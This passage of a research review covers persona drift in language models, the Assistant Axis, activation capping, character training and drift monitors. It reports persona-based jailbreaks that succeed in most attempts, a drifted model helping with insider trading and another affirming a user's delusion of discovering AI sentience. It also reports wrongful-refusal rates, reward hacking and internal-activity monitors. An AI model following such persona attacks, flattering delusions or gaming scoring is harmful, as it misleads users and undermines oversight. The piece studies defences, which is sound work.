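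Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, but does not break down the results by register. Without a system prompt, 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the prompt Anthropic uses on its website. With that prompt, wrongful refusals rose only from 0% to 0.34%. A test of odd wording should therefore use the system prompt that real users will get.

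SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, already varies the style of its prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) lists these variations, which include slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms and misspellings, but not verse or archaic language. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. A natural extension would be to report errors on both harmful and harmless requests for each register.

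Such a benchmark would have to define a refusal carefully. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counted refusals both by looking for typical opening phrases, a common shortcut, and by judging the whole reply. The shortcut overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate (32.8% instead of 20.9%), because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered, and understated Claude Opus 5's (7.0% instead of 11.5%). The error could be larger for literary prompts, since a model that declines in verse is unlikely to use the standard phrases.

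The same study counted the model's own refusals separately from requests that a provider's filter had blocked. On one set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests to Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so the filter caused nearly three quarters of the apparent wrongful refusals. If archaic wording changed the total, testers would need both figures to know whether it had affected the model or only the filter.

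## What keeps the assistant persona in place when the wording is strange?

A developer could train a model to refuse harmful requests written as verse, scripture or newspaper Bengali, but users can always find another register. A more general remedy would keep the model in its assistant persona whatever the wording, by measuring how far it has moved from that persona and pulling it back. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found such a measure in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and used it to pull two of them back. The first author, Christina Lu, is not the Lu who worked on the reworded maths problems in *Adam's Law*.

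### Finding the assistant inside a model

Lu and colleagues began with 275 roles, including *editor*, *jester*, *ghost* and *eldritch*. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote five system prompts for each role, and the team combined these with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", to get 1,200 replies per role. A judge model sorted the replies so the team could drop those in which the model had not taken on the role.

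The team then averaged the model's internal activity, at a layer near the middle of the network, over its replies in each role. This gave one vector (a list of numbers) for each role, such as ghost or editor. They also computed a vector for the model behaving as itself.

Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points differs most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Between 4 and 19 directions were enough to cover 70% of the differences between roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the full range from the consultants' end.

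The Assistant Axis itself comes from a subtraction:

axis = average activity as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

The subtraction produces a direction much like that of the first component. The researchers recommend this method because the first component might represent something else in another model.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, they added multiples of it to the models' activity during replies, a technique called steering. When told to be a debugger and asked for its name, Qwen normally gave its name as Qwen. Steered away from the assistant, it gave the name Alex Carter and described a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering produced the line "I am called C-17" and references to praying to the god of the code. Under strong steering, Llama and Gemma both shifted to theatrical, mystical prose.

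That style resembles the "spiral" personas of 2025. If some models tend to write this way whenever they have drifted far from the assistant persona, mystical vocabulary in a chat log could be a result of the drift rather than its cause.

The base version of Gemma arranged the roles almost identically, so the structure probably comes mostly from the original training text. This fits the idea that models learn which characters belong in which kinds of writing. In Qwen, *eldritch* was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant. But the researchers had told the model to play an eldritch being, so the result doesn't show how the word would affect the model in a question about candle wax.

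### What moves a model along the axis?

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them steadily away.

The team then converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a whole message, and used these to predict the model's position in its next reply. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in that position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than where the model was before.

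If that holds for odd wording, one strange word should lose most of its effect once the user changes the subject. In one conversation, a prompt turned Qwen into an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary how-to questions, the model drifted back to the assistant's range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half the reruns.

Four kinds of message tended to cause drift:

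- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding that it describe what its experience is like
- confiding emotional distress
- asking for writing in a particular voice

Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the model in place.

None of this shows that rare words cause drift. One message that caused it included "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out", and almost all of those words are common. Embeddings mainly capture meaning, so some of the high R² may reflect only the difference between messages about code and messages about grief. Adding each message's average Zipf score to the prediction would be an easy first check on whether rarity contributes anything.

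*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question of wording more directly. The researchers studied Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Two features were active mostly when the model wrote as a character, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. The table shows how often the more influential of the two was active.

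| Setting | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 4.3% |
| Playing an English teacher | 45% |
| Playing a factory robot | 97.5% |
| Playing a dog | 100% |
| Writing a requested story | 100% |

The 4.3% is notable because nobody had asked for a character or a story. The share rose to as much as 23% when users expressed stress, 16.2% when they expressed anger, and about 6% when their messages were playful. The researchers found stage directions and theatrical wording in such replies, and concluded that evocative language from the user makes the state more likely.

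This is close to a direct measurement of an unrequested fictional frame. But the conclusion about evocative language comes from reading samples, not from comparing matched rewordings, and the study didn't measure how rare the words were. It also used small models. Gemma entered the state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns.

Distance from the assistant also predicts harmful answers. In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, a first exchange put the model in one of the 275 roles, and the user then made a harmful request, such as asking for advice on a ransomware attack. The correlation between the model's position after the first exchange and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role. The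 *demon* gave more harmful answers than the *angel*, although the two are about equally far from the assistant.

### Activation capping

Activation capping, the remedy that Lu and colleagues propose, stops a model from moving too far along the axis. At every token, it changes the activity h at a given layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's current position along it. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed.

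Suppose a model's activity were just two numbers and the axis were the first of them, so v = (1, 0), and suppose the threshold τ were 2. At (4, 3), the position is 4, which is above the threshold, so nothing changes. At (−1, 3), the position is −1. The formula gives min(−1 − 2, 0) = −3, and subtracting −3 × (1, 0) moves the activity to (2, 3). The position is now at the threshold, and the second number is unchanged.

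If the second number stood for an archaic style, the model could keep writing "thee" and "thou" without its persona changing. Real models probably don't separate style and persona so fully, since steering along the axis alone produced mystical prose.

The name is slightly confusing, because this "cap" sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the method to stop models from gaming a task's scoring, calls a minimum a floor and a maximum a cap. Both differ from ordinary steering, which pushes every token by the same amount whether or not a correction is needed. Anthropic says it developed capping because constant steering might harm a model's abilities.

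Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers. Without capping, they succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, though Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as "roughly 50%". Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

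A 60% cut from those starting rates would still leave 26% to 35% of the attacks successful. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same tests they report results on, which may make the method look a little better than it is. The best threshold was close to the default assistant's average position, so capping presumably also adjusts a good share of ordinary replies. The benchmark scores suggest this does little harm, but none of the benchmarks covers creative writing or archaic language.

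The effect on long conversations may matter more to ordinary users. In one such conversation, a simulated user came to believe they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen told them "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the team replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the belief. This is a single illustrative case, though, and neither capped model is a frontier model or was using step-by-step reasoning.

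### Training a character into the model

Character training builds the persona during post-training, so that it needs less correction later. AI companies use it but publish few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released an open version with three steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
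2. A teacher model answers a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the teacher's kind of answer more likely and the model's own kind less likely.
3. The model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on these texts, which fill in details that the constitution leaves out.

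Researchers trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one, into three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They told the models to drop any role-play and answer naturally. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained ones mostly stayed in character.

In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said "Tell me more". A classifier still recognised the trained persona in the second reply, with an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the third step of training, the score was 0.79.

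The trained persona thus persisted in a bland context. But a developer worried about strange wording needs a level-headed assistant that persists in a florid context, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test that. One of their examples is encouraging, though. When asked where to buy steroids, a model with the poetic persona replied with an image of rivers carving stone, but it still didn't help. It had changed its style but not its conduct, which is what a developer would want from an assistant that answers in verse.

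Maiya and colleagues report that training had little effect on general abilities, except with the malicious persona, but some scores changed noticeably. After Qwen 2.5 7B was trained on a persona meant to promote human flourishing, its score on Winogrande, a test of common sense, rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Developers who train a persona for stability should therefore check that its answers are still true.

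### System prompts and reminders

Writing "stay in your role" in the system prompt is much easier, but the model can follow that instruction less as the conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own instructions, such as replying only in French. Within eight rounds, the copy being tested followed its own instructions noticeably less and had begun to adopt the other's.

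Li and colleagues also measured attention in a smaller version of Llama 2. The share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, but dropped each time the other speaker added text. They think this drop causes the drift, though they observed only that the two occur together. If they are right, strange text weakens the instructions mainly by being long. A rare word would weaken them slightly more than a common one, since it usually takes up more tokens, but its genre would not matter.

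Models newer than Llama 2 also drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play students with ADHD through 28-turn conversations. Repeating the whole persona description during the conversation reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Sending these only when a monitor detected drift worked no better than sending them on a schedule.

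The most effective method was to have a monitor write a specific correction for whatever had changed, which reduced drift by 87%. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the monitor had access to the model's scores on the same questionnaire that measured the result. The test also used assigned characters, which may fade for different reasons than the default assistant does.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the default assistant by giving 23 models part of a long coding session and then asking an unrelated question, such as what their favourite programming language was. The study scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were. Compared with meaningless filler of the same length, the coding session shifted the scores of 17 models by at least 0.3 points. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5's score shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6's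 hardly changed.

A short reminder returned nearly all the models to the assistant persona. However, the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the researchers then asked about its preferences, so the model may have repeated the reminder. On new formatting tasks, the reminder did no better than a placebo that didn't mention the persona.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that coding keeps models close to the assistant persona, but the two groups may be measuring different things. Ding and colleagues scored the manner of the answers, and steering a model along one internal axis didn't reproduce their score. Their scores also depend on the judge. When they extended the test to 57 sessions, five judge models disagreed even about the direction of the average shift. A figure for "persona drift" is therefore hard to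 interpret without knowing how it was measured.

Instructions that describe a situation or a specific behaviour seem to work better than ones that repeat who the model is supposed to be. The warning in *Mind Viruses* listed the requests that an agent should refuse. An equivalent for strange wording might be "Users may write in an archaic or literary style. Answer factually unless they ask for fiction." Nobody seems to have tested such an instruction.

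### Clarifying what the user wants

Other remedies change the conversation rather than the model. The simplest is to label fiction. Stories that a user had requested changed Gemma's truth readings much less than unlabelled conversations did, and Geoff Lewis could have seen that he was reading fiction if the first line had been "This is an invented report." But a label only works if the system recognises that it is writing fiction, and labelling the content doesn't make it safe. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental distress and found that most models were too willing to help with creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress was apparent.

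A chatbot could also ask, "Do you want a factual answer or a story in this style?" The user's reply would be far stronger evidence of what they want than any word in the original prompt. Claude sometimes did something similar when it received three hyphens. But asking adds an extra turn, which would soon irritate users if every "thee" prompted a question. Asking makes most sense when the two readings are about equally likely and would lead to very different replies.

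A third option is to have another model restate the request in plain words before the chatbot answers it. This would remove both rare words and genre cues, so we wouldn't need to know which of them is responsible. Some indirect evidence supports it. Common wording improved accuracy on maths problems by about 8 points, and Gemma refused more harmful requests when Karne stated them bluntly. However, the rewriting model still has to read the strange words and might misunderstand them. If the user wants an explanation of a line from a psalm, the plain version also removes the line they asked about. Giving the chatbot both versions would avoid that loss but bring the genre cues back.

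### Watching for drift in deployed models

Lu and colleagues suggest that a company could track a model's position on the Assistant Axis during real conversations. This requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has for most commercial models. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on related monitoring. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that monitors that read internal activity are becoming more urgent because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The monitors are meant to detect misaligned behaviour in general, and persona drift is only one possible cause of such behaviour.

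Customers who use a model through an API have only text to work with. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for them that checks each prompt against reference texts, which users can write themselves. Such a detector could easily flag an unusual style as a change of persona, just as a badly designed truth probe can label a statement false because of its style.

False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose, as an invented example, that one conversation in 1,000 involves harmful drift, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 21 of every 1,000 conversations, and only one of those would be a real case. The other 20 would probably come disproportionately from people writing novels or prayers, whose conversations look more like the real cases than those of people writing spreadsheets.

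### Who pays for a fixed persona?

Novelists have the most obvious reason to object. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the two features for immersive writing, the characters became simpler, and the result read like an assistant trying to write a story. Requests for a particular voice also move a model away from the assistant persona, so a system that prevented all such movement would work against the writer's request. A developer could lift the restriction whenever a user requests fiction, but people who want harmful answers often present their requests as fiction or role-play.

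Capping appears to be a milder restriction than that. With capping, Qwen still played the information broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is reasonable when a user wants stock tips, though it would frustrate someone writing a thriller.

People who role-play with AI companions also want a stable persona, but one other than the default assistant. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, tested 27 companion personas on four models in 2,008 conversations and found that no combination of model and settings reliably stayed in role. A constant pull towards the default assistant could make this worse.

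A model can play a character while keeping much of the assistant persona. Danilov and colleagues found that characters the model played kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of replies, even when the model was playing a dog. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model playing a distinctive character still uses the assistant as its reference when asked whether it wrote a text. In principle, developers could keep the assistant's judgement while letting its voice vary. Characters in a written story mostly lacked the assistant's features, so this approach might work better for role-play than for novels.

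When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant, the models became much less likely to describe their purpose in spiritual or religious terms, which may be a troubling sign for religious users. The base version of Llama also described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. These were base models completing sentences such as "My job is to", so the finding doesn't show how a capped chatbot would treat a believer. But Gemma's *prophet* role is near the far end of the first component, and a user who wants help writing a prayer could plausibly get something closer in style to a business memo.

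People who write in dialect could be treated worse even though they never asked the model to play a character. Deas and McKeown found that models encode writers of African American Language as less competent than writers of the same content in White Mainstream English. A monitor that relies on similar internal signals might flag dialect writers more often. Rewriting their messages in "plainer" words would usually mean converting them to standard English, which could change the meaning and would treat their normal way of writing as a fault.

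Developers could measure this drawback by sending the same everyday requests in dialect and in standard English, then comparing the share of tokens at which the cap changes the model's activity. If that share were much higher for dialect, the cap would be changing the model's activity because of the wording alone.
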